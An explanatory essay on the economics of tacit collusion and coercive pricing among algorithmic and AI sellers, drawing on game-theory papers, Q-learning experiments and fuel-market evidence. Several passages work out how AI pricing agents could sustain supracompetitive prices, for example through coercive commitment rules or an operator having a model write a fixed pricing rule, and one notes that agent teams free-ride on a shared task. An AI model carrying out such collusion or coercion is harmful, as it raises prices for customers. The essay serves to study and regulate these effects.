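The standard model comes from *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). Several firms choose how much to produce. They can't see each other's output, but they all see the market price, which falls when total output rises or demand is weak. The firms hold output down until the price drops below a trigger level. They then all produce at the competitive level for a set number of rounds before cutting back again.

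Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but fight anyway, because if a low price had no consequences, each firm would gain by producing a little more and blaming demand. A price war can therefore be a sign of a working cartel, and someone who counts price cuts as evidence of conflict could mistake it for a cartel falling apart.

The cost of these wars depends on how well the signal separates cheating from bad luck. Take the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma table, so that a round of cheating gains 2 and a round of price war costs 2 compared with cooperation. Let $p$ be the chance of a false alarm in a round when everyone cooperates and $q$ the chance of an alarm when one agent cheats. If each war lasts $T$ rounds and the agents hardly discount the future, cheating doesn't pay when

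$$q-2p\ge\frac1T$$

Cheating raises the chance of a war by only $q-p$. The extra $p$ appears because false alarms would have interrupted some of the lost cooperation anyway, so the cheater loses less than $2T$ in a war. If wars are just frequent enough to deter cheating, the agents spend a share $p/(q-p)$ of their time fighting. An alarm must therefore be more than twice as likely under cheating as under cooperation, or no war will be long enough to deter cheating.

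### Judging sales every hour or every day

Suppose A and B have settled on a high price for kettles, but B can offer private discounts. Both can see A's sales. If B discounts for a whole day, A's sales that day fall by twice their usual random variation (two standard deviations).

If B discounts for only an hour, A loses 1/24 as many sales. Random variation in sales is only $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9, times smaller over an hour than over a day, because good and bad hours partly cancel out over a day. B's discount therefore shifts A's hourly sales by $2/4.9$, or about 0.41, of an hourly standard deviation. B's gain from cheating for one round falls 24-fold.

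The table applies the condition above, assuming sales are normally distributed. Each entry uses the cutoff for A's sales that deters cheating with the fewest wars.

| Length of each price war | Time at war if the sellers set prices and judge sales daily | Time at war if they do both hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6% | no cutoff deters cheating |
| 4 days | 2% | 72% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 36% |

With two-day wars, the daily cutoff is about 1.8 standard deviations below normal sales. A's sales fall that low on 57% of days when B cheats and 3.4% of days when it doesn't, so a false alarm occurs about once every 30 days. If A checks hourly and sets the cutoff the same number of standard deviations below normal hourly sales, a false alarm occurs about once every 30 hours, and cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 3.4% to 8%. A lower cutoff would produce fewer false alarms but miss more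 cheating.

Longer wars make a stricter cutoff possible, so 30-day wars take up less total time than four-day wars. Even so, hourly sellers would spend over a third of their time in 30-day wars. A month-long war is also a weak threat to an agent that expects to be replaced next week.

One remedy is to keep hourly prices but add up 24 hours of sales before judging whether anyone cheated. This restores the shift of two standard deviations, but it works only if the sellers can't act on the sales figures during the day. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, by Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), explains why the scheme fails when they can. After a good morning, a seller can cheat in the afternoon with little risk of failing the daily test. After a bad morning, both sellers have a reason to behave well to avoid a price war. Each therefore expects the other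 to help make up for a bad morning, which makes cheating in the morning more attractive.

Pooling can still work if something stops the sellers from reacting early. A platform could limit each seller to one price change a day, or hold back everyone's sales figures until the evening. In this example, either rule would help the sellers collude, even though it might look like a way to slow collusion down.

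### The length of a round, the reporting delay and patience

Meeting "more often" can mean that agents change their actions more often, receive information sooner, or care more about the future. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates these changes. If agents observe each other perfectly, all three make cooperation easier in the same way.

With noisy information, greater patience still makes cooperation easier. But when agents are already patient, shorter rounds and faster reports make cooperation harder. Shorter rounds leave less evidence for each decision, and faster reports let agents adjust their behaviour to evidence that is still incomplete.

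The harm also depends on whether the signals reveal cheating or good conduct. Suppose two agents maintain a shared service, with the same payoffs as before. Outages occur on average once every ten days if both work and once a day if one shirks, so shirking makes an outage about ten times as likely in any given hour or minute. The agents can therefore punish outages by both stopping work for a while. By the formula above, they would spend about 11% of their time in punishment, however short the rounds become.

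Now suppose the agents see only completed repairs, which arrive once a day on average if both work and once every ten days if one shirks. About 96% of hours pass without a repair when both work, and 99.6% when one shirks. Punishing each hour without a repair would mean punishing almost every hour, so cooperation fails. If the agents instead have to commit to an effort level for a week, a week without repairs is strong evidence of shirking, because it has about a 0.1% chance if both work and a 50% chance if one shirks. Punishments of just over two weeks would then deter shirking and take up about 0.2% of the time.

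Delay can help even when signals reveal cheating. Suppose the maintenance agents can change their effort every hour but receive the outage log only once a day, and punish only days with two or more outages. Two outages in a day are rare unless someone shirks, so the agents would need longer punishments, of about 11 days, but would spend only about 5% of their time in punishment. A single threat at the end of the day also deters shirking in all 24 hours, because an agent that hasn't seen the log can't tell when shirking has become safe.

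### When faster moves make collusion impossible

The maintenance agents can punish outages however short their rounds are, whereas the kettle sellers do worse and worse as theirs get shorter. An outage is a sudden event that carries a lot of information on its own, but evidence from sales builds up gradually. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that gradual evidence can eliminate collusion entirely. They assume that:

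- two firms sell identical goods and choose how much to supply
- noisy information about the price arrives continuously, without sudden events
- the price depends only on total supply, not on which firm supplied it
- both firms can respond quickly to new information.

Under these conditions, as the time between moves shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn together falls to what they would earn in the one-round equilibrium.

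In the proof, the gain from cheating for one round shrinks in proportion to the length of the round, so the increase in the chance of punishment needed to deter cheating can shrink in the same proportion. The chance of a false alarm shrinks only roughly with the square root of the length. If rounds become 100 times shorter, false alarms become only about ten times rarer per round, so there are about ten times as many per day. As rounds keep getting shorter, the price wars that false alarms trigger eventually destroy everything the firms gain from colluding.

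In a numerical example, each of two firms earns 0.111 a year without collusion and would earn 0.125 if they split the monopoly profit equally. If the firms move 100 times a year, neither can average more than 0.113. Profits also fall when moves are very infrequent, because a cheater then earns too much before anyone responds, so collusion is easiest at intermediate frequencies. The example uses very noisy prices, with a daily standard deviation slightly larger than the monopoly price, so its frequencies don't apply to a real marketplace.

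More elaborate agreements don't generally help the firms collude. If they take turns as the monopolist and penalize the firm that should be producing nothing when the price is low, the monopolist gains by overproducing, since this lowers the price and prolongs its turn. Side payments tied to the price cause the same conflict, because rewarding one firm for keeping the price up gives the other a reason to push it down. But if the monopolist is already producing at full capacity, it can't overproduce, and the firms can collude fully by taking turns and using side payments.

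Fudenberg, Maskin and Levine (1994) prove in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient players can still sustain nearly all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows if cheating by one player produces a different pattern of signals from cheating by another. The players can then punish the cheater and reward the others, so punishment doesn't have to lower their total payoff. The theorem keeps the signals fixed as patience increases, whereas in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, shorter rounds also make each signal less informative.

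A cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid used mostly in animal feed, found data on individual companies useful. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the members first tried to hold a target price, but when the price fell they couldn't tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. This gave the members information about each company, pooled over a month.

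For AI sellers, a monthly report of each agent's sales could therefore help collusion more than a live feed of the average price. Posted prices help even more, because an agent that can read every rival's price has little need to infer cheating from sales. The impossibility result doesn't apply to the kettle market as long as customers pay the posted prices.

The same mathematics applies to agents that share a task. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe partners who can't see each other's effort and whose joint output is noisy. If they watch the output continuously and can react quickly, they can't do better than in the one-round game, where each leaves too much of the work to the others. A team of agents may therefore free-ride more if its operator gives it a live score for its joint output than if the operator scores it once a week.

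### When one agent is too small to notice

A large group makes it harder to detect any single cheater. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this with differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals' records in a database. Suppose one agent changes its action. The signals satisfy the condition if, for every possible event $E$, the probability before the change, $P(E)$, and the probability after it, $P'(E)$, satisfy

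$$P(E)\le e^{\epsilon}P'(E)+\gamma$$

Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ mean that the signals reveal almost nothing about any one agent. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of $\delta$, Pai and colleagues prove that no agent in equilibrium can be passing up a one-round gain larger than

$$\eta=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(\epsilon+\gamma)$$

An agent passes up an immediate gain only because it could be punished later, and that punishment can depend only on the signals. If one agent's action barely changes the signals, it barely changes the chance of punishment.

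Suppose a platform with 10,000 agents reveals the actions of ten of them, chosen at random, after every round, and the agents learn nothing more from their own profits. Then $\epsilon$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 10/10,000, or 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent could be giving up a gain of at most 0.019. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 on a scale of 0 to 5, or 0.4 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is far above the limit, so threats could not support cooperation. With five agents and one revealed action, however, the limit is 3.8, which is larger than any possible gain, so it does not rule out cooperation.

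The result concerns group size more than speed of play. If agents move more often while the noise per hour stays the same, each signal becomes less informative, but the discount factor rises, which loosens the limit. The result also depends on how the platform reports behaviour. If it publishes a complete log with names, an agent in a group of 10,000 is as easy to observe as an agent in a group of two.

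Pai and colleagues point out that noise removes bad outcomes as well as good ones. A large group that can't sustain a cartel by threats also can't use threats to sustain arrangements that leave everyone worse off than in the one-round game.

### Experiments with people

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested the predicted effect of interaction frequency with human players in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*. They ran a two-player market in which each player chose to supply 3 or 4 units, and the expected payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players saw only the price, which was 12 minus total supply, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. One extra unit lowered the price by 1, so players could infer little from a single price about whether the other player had cheated.

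Each group of players had to keep the same quantity for one, two or three periods. After each block of periods, the game continued with probability 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74 respectively. In theory, players could sustain collusion only when they held quantities for two periods. Choosing a new quantity every period left them with too little evidence of cheating, and choosing one every three periods made cheating too profitable.

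Without communication, the prediction failed. Players cooperated in 28%, 24% and 23% of choices with holding times of one, two and three periods, and the differences were not statistically significant. When players could chat at the start of each game, collusion was significantly more common with a holding time of two periods than with one or three, as the theory predicts. But chat had a much larger effect than frequency did, and without it most pairs seem never to have reached an agreement.

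Frequency has a stronger effect when people can see what their partner did. Bigoni and colleagues cite a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which players had perfect information. The median cooperation rate was 90% when players could change their choices almost continuously and near zero when they could change them only once.

### Experiments with learning algorithms

Q-learning algorithms can learn to start price wars like those in Green and Porter's model. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), Calvano and colleagues placed them in a market adapted from that model, where demand was noisy and the algorithms could not see rivals' output. With enough time, they learned to collude without being told to. Either cheating or weak demand could lower the price and set off a price war, which was harsh at first and then faded. Noise therefore doesn't prevent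 these algorithms from learning to collude, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the time between moves became very short.

Noise can also raise profits without any threat of punishment. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a financial market in which Q-learning traders with private information trade alongside others whose orders are random. The informed traders do best as a group if each trades cautiously, because large orders reveal their information through the price. They earned supracompetitive profits with both low and high noise. With little noise, they learned to punish one another when the price suggested that someone had traded too aggressively. With a lot of noise, the price revealed little about what the others had done, and the profits came from a bias in learning instead.

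The bias arises because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it took. If an aggressive trade happens to lose money, its estimate drops and the learner stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. If the trade happens to make an unusually large profit, the learner repeats it and later results correct the estimate. Aggressive trades are more exposed to random price movements, so the learners wrongly discard them more often than cautious ones. They then trade cautiously, as a cartel would want, without deterring each other.

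This limits how far the earlier theory applies to learning algorithms. Sannikov and Skrzypacz rule out collusion among agents that choose the best response to each other. Agents that have mistakenly discarded the best response can keep earning high profits at noise levels where threats of punishment would fail. Adding noise to a market's data could therefore weaken punishment without helping customers or other traders.

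### What remains untested for language-model agents

No published experiment with language-model agents seems to have separately varied how often the agents move and how noisy the signal is. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers had unequal access to past data, but that comparison changed who could see the data, not how accurate the data were or how often the sellers moved.

To test this theory, an experiment would have to fix the amount of noise per simulated hour, then vary how long agents hold their prices, how often they receive reports and how likely the relationship is to continue. Adding the same amount of noise to every round of an ordinary repeated game would not be enough, because doubling the number of rounds per day would also double the number of equally informative signals, which removes the effect the theory describes.

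The effect on language-model agents is hard to predict. An agent that reads its full history might pool sales data from many rounds before reacting, even if nobody tells it to. In theory, this delay encourages its partners to cheat, but only if they notice the opportunity. Two agents that overlook it could keep colluding at interaction frequencies where fully rational sellers would not.

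## Speed and timing among pricing algorithms

The models so far assume that sellers change prices equally often. On a real marketplace, one seller may reprice every few minutes and another once a week. The faster seller can then push both prices up, even if the slower one cares only about immediate profit and so couldn't collude in the usual way.

A pricing agent can be made faster in three ways. Suppose agent A reprices its kettles every ten minutes and competes with agent B. A's operator could have it reprice every minute, so that its price can change more often. The operator could give A a live feed of B's price instead of a daily one, so that A responds sooner when B's price changes. Or the operator could rewrite A's pricing rule every month instead of every year, which would make A's behaviour less predictable. A rule that stays in force longer is a form of commitment, because B can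 count on it.

### How often online retailers reprice

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documented large differences in pricing speed between online retailers. The October 2021 version of the paper covers hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. It doesn't reveal which retailer is which.

| When the retailer can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price of identical products compared with the fastest retailer |
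|---|---|---|
| Any hour (fastest) | 37% | – |
| Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| Daily, between 3 and 6 a.m. | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| Weekly, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| Weekly, early on Sunday | 2.4% | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers reacted to price changes by slower ones. After one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer made 0.8 more changes to the same product over the next 72 hours than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. The other fast retailer made 0.3 more, an increase of 34%. Both could change prices within the hour, but these responses took roughly two to three days. A seller's repricing schedule therefore doesn't reliably indicate how quickly it responds to a rival.

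The price gaps are consistent with fast sellers undercutting slow ones, but they don't prove it, because the five retailers also differ in costs, customers and convenience, and the comparison controls only for product and time. Brown and MacKay also fit a model to these retailers' average prices and market shares. They estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with simultaneous pricing. Those estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how sellers respond to each other.

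### How a fast seller can raise a slow rival's price

The theory behind these estimates concerns speed alone. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, add commitment and get much higher prices. In their numerical example, two sellers have no costs, and seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=1-0.75\,p_i+0.5\,p_j$$

where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. If the rival charges $p_j$, the price that earns seller $i$ the most is $(2+p_j)/3$. Two sellers that set prices at the same moment therefore both charge 1. A cartel would charge 2.

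| What the fast seller has | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant response only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A seller that can commit to a price but can't respond quickly becomes a leader. It charges a little more than the competitive price because its rival will then raise its own price by a smaller amount. This might explain why prices ended up above the competitive level when Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a myopic one.

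When the fast seller can respond instantly but cannot commit, the roles are reversed. If the slow seller cut its price, the fast one would cut too, so the cut would win few customers. The slow seller therefore charges 1.14, and the fast one undercuts it at 1.05.

A fast seller with both advantages can do far better by installing a rule that charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise makes the best immediate reply to the rival's price. The fast seller chooses these two prices so that its rival gains nothing by charging something other than 2.15. The slow seller earns 0.76 at 2.15, and the most it can earn at any other price is also 0.76, at a price of 1.14.

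This works even if the slow seller doesn't care about the future, because the response arrives before it can change its price again. The threat is therefore to its current profit, whereas ordinary retaliation threatens only later profits.

The fast seller needs a way to commit to not undercutting its rival. Once the rival is charging 2.15, the fast seller's best immediate price is 1.38, which would earn it about 1.44 instead of 1.21 and leave the rival with 0.17. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. A fixed pricing rule provides the commitment for as long as the rule stays unchanged.

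Buyers can end up worse off in the coercive case than under a cartel. Consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay), calculated from the demand formula, is 2.25 at competitive prices, 1.00 under the cartel, and slightly below 1.00 in the coercive case.

The size of the effect depends on relative speed. Brown and MacKay measure the advantage as the share of the slow seller's pricing period that remains once the fast seller has responded. If seller A reprices kettles every ten minutes and seller B every hour, A can respond after ten minutes, and its new price then stands for the remaining 50, so its advantage is 0.83. With full commitment, the fast seller in the example earns more than its share of the cartel's profit once the advantage exceeds about 0.5, and the slow seller's price exceeds the cartel's once the advantage passes about 0.8. If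 both sellers became 60 times faster, the advantage would stay at 0.83, whereas in the ordinary retaliation model, faster repricing by everyone makes collusion easier.

The slow seller also has little reason to catch up. If matching its rival's speed brought back simultaneous pricing, its profit would fall from 0.76 to 0.75. Similarly, in the 2023 model, firms that can choose how often to reprice end up with different speeds because each prefers to be faster or slower than its rival.

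### Rules that look competitive

The coercive rule is complicated, and the slow seller has to know about it. Much simpler rules can also raise prices. Suppose the fast seller instantly matches the slow seller's price, $p$. The slow seller's sales are then $1-0.75p+0.5p$, or $1-0.25p$, and its most profitable price is 2, the same as the cartel's. The slow seller could find this price by trying out different ones, without knowing that the other seller exists.

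If the fast seller always charges 10% less than its rival, the slow seller's sales become $1-0.3p$, so it charges 1.67 and the fast seller charges 1.50. Customers see one seller always undercutting the other, but both prices are at least 50% above the competitive level. The fast seller earns 1.06, more than it would from matching. MacKay and Brown likewise told the UK's competition authority that a fast algorithm may look competitive because the firm using it charges less than its rivals, even though the algorithm raises prices for all of them.

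Both calculations assume that the slow seller finds its best price. In the 2025 paper, a rival that sees only its own results and gradually adjusts its price toward higher profit still ends up above the competitive price when it faces a suitable linear rule. A newer abstract of the paper adds simulations with a rival that uses a learning rule, and Brown and MacKay report that prices quickly converge to the coercive outcome.

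Language-model agents may have difficulty keeping this kind of commitment. An agent that chooses its price afresh each round could switch from 1.93 to 1.38 for the extra profit, which would undo the arrangement. An operator could avoid this by having the model write a pricing rule for simple software to carry out. None of these results comes from an experiment with language-model agents, so it is still unknown how well they would stick to a profitable rule.

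### Whether to call it collusion

Brown and MacKay call the high prices coercive rather than collusive because the fast seller imposes them and the slow seller just responds as profitably as it can. The slow seller hasn't agreed to anything and expects no reward in later rounds, and its profit rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. With the 10% discount rule, both sellers gain, but the slow one still isn't cooperating, because it would behave the same way if its customers cared less about price.

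"Coercion" describes these cases better than "collusion", which could lead an investigator to look for a second participant and test for retaliation against a forced price cut. That test would miss the problem, because the coercive rule responds to a cut with the best immediate reply, as an ordinary competitive seller would. The rule behaves unusually when the rival's price is high. If the rival charges 2.15, a competitive seller would drop to 1.38, but the rule keeps the price at 1.93. A test would therefore have to raise the rival's price and check whether the fast seller passes up the extra immediate profit from a lower price.

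The law doesn't fit these cases well. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, as requiring an express agreement to coordinate. Economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that regulators have great difficulty acting against a price that merely seems wrong if they can't point to a threat or an agreement. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article MacKay co-wrote, treats coercive pricing, which involves a threat but no agreement, as a separate kind of harm that needs its own policy response.

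A pending case involves similar allegations. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company used a secret algorithm to identify products on which rivals tended to match its price, raise its own prices on them, and keep those prices high after rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations.

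### When both sellers can respond quickly

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two sellers that both have fast algorithms. Their conclusion is stronger than that of the folk theorem, because permanent competition is not an equilibrium in their model. They assume that:

- each algorithm sets a price based only on the rival's current price, and responds almost instantly
- sellers get occasional chances to replace their algorithms, at random times and never both at once
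- a seller replacing its algorithm can first work out the rival's rule by trying out different prices
- its choice of a new algorithm depends only on the rival's current one, whatever happened earlier.

When sellers can charge only a high or a low price, there are four possible algorithms: always charge high, always charge low, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. The payoffs are those in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, so the sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low price.

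Suppose A always charges the low price. B earns 1 for now whether it does the same or installs the matching algorithm. But if B installs the matching algorithm, then when A next gets a chance to replace its own algorithm, it faces a rival that will match its price. Each seller would earn 1 at the low price or 3 at the high price, so A also chooses to match, starting from the high price, and both earn 3. Because B can foresee this, it would never choose to charge the low price unconditionally.

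The high price then lasts, because a seller that switched to the low price would gain customers only for the instant before its rival matched it, and would then earn 1 until its next chance to revise. The matching rule is also safer than always charging the high price, which a rival could exploit until the next revision.

With these payoffs, the high price is the only long-run outcome in the model, however often the sellers revise their algorithms. The same holds for two standard demand formulas, including a version of the one that Calvano and colleagues used. Some other payoffs also allow an outcome in which the sellers take turns undercutting each other. The result is weaker with more than two prices. Neither seller earns less than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly half the monopoly profit or more.

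This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that sellers ignore the past. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, relax it by letting each seller's choice depend on every algorithm that either has used. Collusion is then unavoidable only if sellers replace their algorithms very rarely. In their example, the high price is the only outcome when the discount factor between revisions is 0.4, but many outcomes, including permanent competition, are possible when it is 0.85.

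At an interest rate of 5% a year, a discount factor of 0.4 means that each seller revises its algorithm about once every 30 years, and a factor of 0.85 means about once every three and a half years. Lamba and Zhuk consider five revisions a year realistic, which gives a factor of about 0.99. Sellers who revise that often are therefore well inside the range where competition can survive.

Lamba and Zhuk reply that competition survives only if sellers hold strange beliefs. In one sequence they computed that would deter a seller from switching to the matching algorithm, the sellers choose the low-price algorithm 13 times in a row, then the high-price one, and then continue irregularly. They think real sellers are unlikely to expect anything like this. This is a reasonable argument that fast algorithms favour high prices, but it doesn't show that collusion is unavoidable.

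The assumption that sellers can read each other's rules fits some algorithms better than others. A rival can learn a fixed table of responses by trying each price once, but that isn't enough to learn the behaviour of a language-model agent whose responses also depend on its price history, the wording of its prompt or chance.

### When updates don't coincide

Most experiments with Q-learners have both sellers update their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested how much this matters. Two Q-learners competed in the standard two-seller market, updating their prices at random times. Whenever one updated, the other updated at the same moment with probability $q$. At $q=1$ they always updated together, and at $q=0$ they updated independently. In the main experiments each learner made about a million updates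 whatever the value of $q$, so changing $q$ affected how often they updated together but not how often each one updated.

The study measured collusion by applying the usual index to profits instead of prices. It also compared how trained and untrained learners reacted to a forced price cut.

Learners with no memory of past prices colluded only when their updates tended to coincide. Each setting had 100 runs. Because the learners chose from a fixed set of 20 prices, even a competitive equilibrium could score up to 0.043, so Conjeaud and colleagues treated any lower score as competitive. At $q=0$ the results were close to the competitive outcome.

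Simultaneous updates can help two learning algorithms move from a low price to a high one. When both charge the low price, profits are poor and each learner's estimate of that price's value gradually falls. If they update together, both estimates drop below those for the high price at about the same time, so both learners switch. The higher profits then encourage them to stay there for a while. If they update separately, the first to try the high price loses money because its rival is still charging the low one, and it goes back. In one demonstration, the learners alternated between high and low prices for 100,000 simultaneous updates. When the experimenters then made the updates independent, the learners ended up charging the low price most of the time.

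Learners that could see their rival's current price kept their profits high even at $q=0$, and they still punished price cuts before returning to high prices. Learners that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed a high $q$ to collude, and at low values they showed hardly any pattern of punishment. An average can hide a recent cut, so a learner may respond late, weakly or not at all.

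Conjeaud and colleagues report that at low values of $q$, these last learners earned barely more than sellers pricing at random. The sellers chose from 15 prices running from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, even two sellers picking from these prices at random would earn profits roughly a fifth above the competitive level, or about 0.4 on the profit index. Independent timing therefore seems to have prevented the learners from developing a system of punishment, but not to have brought their profits down to the competitive level. Their profits may have been close to those from random pricing simply because they learned very little.

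This weakens one of the study's recommendations, that platforms should show sellers average prices instead of current ones. The change would probably make retaliation harder for such learners to discover, but it is unclear whether customers would pay less. The experiments also involved only two sellers, with ten runs for each value of $q$.

An earlier study supports the finding about current prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), the economist Timo Klein had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. According to Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, they still learned to collude. When sellers take turns, each can respond to a price that its rival has already posted and can't change until the next turn. Collusion therefore doesn't require simultaneous moves if each learner can see the price it is responding to.

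In the kettle market, where prices are public, random update times would do little to protect customers from learning algorithms that track current prices, but would help more against those that see only their own profits.

### German fuel stations

The best-known market evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German fuel stations as they adopted pricing software. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted the software, and did not change in local monopolies. Lamba and Zhuk quote a 2021 abstract stating that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted.

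A 28% rise in margins raises the price at the pump by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50, a 28% higher margin would add 2.8 cents, or about 2%, to the price.

The higher margins seem to come from how stations compete with each other. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, monopolies should have benefited too.

It is harder to tell exactly how this happened. Stations with the software changed prices more often, according to Brown and MacKay's summary of the study, but the price data don't show what rules the software followed or why. Two algorithms might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have followed fixed matching rules of the kind that Lamba and Zhuk describe, without any learning. In the 2021 version of their earlier paper, Brown and MacKay mention both collusion and commitment by both sellers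 as possible explanations. Stations could also have ended up with similar prices because they bought software from the same supplier.

Margins did not rise when only one of two neighbouring stations adopted the software, which counts against the explanation that a single fast station coerced its slower neighbour. This doesn't refute the coercion model, because the model requires a large enough speed advantage and a rule that stays in place, and these stations seem not to have met those conditions.

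Evidence from another fuel market gives some support to the idea that unequal speed matters. Brown and MacKay cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues of a retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and respond to its rivals' prices. The study found that differences in pricing frequency raised prices.

### Limiting how often prices can change

Regulators could respond by limiting how often all sellers can change their prices. Western Australia has done this for fuel since 2001. Under its FuelWatch scheme, fuel stations must all update their prices at the same time, once a day, and the government publishes the prices to help drivers compare them.

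Australia's competition authority and academic economists have long disagreed about the effect of FuelWatch. Conjeaud and colleagues, citing three evaluations published between 2009 and 2025, say that the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement. They contrast FuelWatch with Germany's policy, which also made fuel prices public but let stations change them whenever they liked. A 2026 evaluation by Montag and colleagues found that the German policy increased competition.

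FuelWatch is weak evidence about the effect of frequency alone, because the scheme not only reduced the number of price changes but also made them coincide and made every price easy to see. The contrast with Germany suggests that publishing prices isn't enough to cause the problem, but the two markets differ in many other ways. FuelWatch also began long before today's pricing agents, so its early effects reflect decisions by people.

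In theory, a common daily update could have both good and bad effects. It removes any speed advantage, so no station can coerce a slower one. It also gives a station that undercuts its rivals a full day of extra sales, which should make collusion harder to sustain. But memoryless Q-learners need simultaneous updates to collude, and a fixed time each day makes it easier for sellers to raise prices together. If the academic view of FuelWatch is right, this last effect may have outweighed the others.

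A platform could try to remove speed advantages without creating a common moment for price rises by giving every seller the same number of price updates a day, at random times. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest random timing as a way to disrupt collusion, but in their experiments it had little effect on learners that could see current prices. Platforms may also be unwilling to try it. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a platform that puts its sellers' profits first does better by giving some sellers faster tools than others, because this softens competition without requiring them to coordinate.

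A rule could instead limit only price increases, letting stations cut prices at any time but raise them only at noon. Stations could still punish an undercutter within minutes, and the punishment would last at least until the next noon, which would help a cartel deter its members from undercutting. But raising prices would become riskier, because rivals that didn't raise theirs at the same noon couldn't follow until the next day. Which effect is larger depends on whether sellers find it harder to agree on a high price or to maintain it, so an evaluation of the rule would have to measure price wars and price rises separately.

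## Fast reactions, crowding and escalation into conflict

The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement, but an agent that retaliates against a mistake may start a conflict that neither side wanted. If the agents interact quickly, the mistake comes sooner and people have less time to step in. Fast agents can also harm each other without retaliating, by reacting to the same falling price or drawing on the same limited resource.

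### Retaliating against a mistake

Suppose agents A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma by tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, but each plays the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time. The chance that at least one errs in a given round is $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. That takes about 50 days at one round a day, or 50 seconds at one round a second.

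If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Only another error can break the pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

Let $x_t$ be the chance that an agent cooperates in round $t$. An agent cooperates if its partner just cooperated and it doesn't err, or if its partner just defected and it does err:

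$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t+0.01\,(1-x_t)$$

If the agents start with full cooperation, this gives $x_t=0.5+0.5\times0.98^t$. The chance of cooperation falls to 68% after 50 rounds and 57% after 100, then approaches 50%. Rarer errors would slow the decline but not change the limit. In the long run, the four cells of the payoff table become equally likely, so each agent averages 2.25 instead of 3.

At one round a second, the pair gets within a percentage point of that long-run rate in a little over three minutes. An operator who reads the logs once a day would find a conflict that had already run for hours. But faster play makes the first mistake happen sooner only if the chance of a mistake per round stays the same. If mistakes come from a network fault that occurs once every 50 days, the first one takes just as long at either speed.

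Both agents in this conflict see every move correctly, but they can't tell that one of the moves was unintended. Price wars caused by noisy sales figures, by contrast, involve doubt about what the other agent did.

### How much to forgive

A simple repair is to cooperate after some of the partner's defections, chosen at random. Game theorists call this generous tit-for-tat. With a 1% error rate and a probability $g$ of forgiving each defection, the long-run cooperation rate is

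$$x=\frac{0.01+0.98\,g}{1-0.98\,(1-g)}$$

Forgiveness also weakens the threat of retaliation. An agent that deliberately defects gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates, which happens with probability $1-g$. Ignoring the small effect of errors, the threat deters defection only if $3\delta(1-g)\ge2$.

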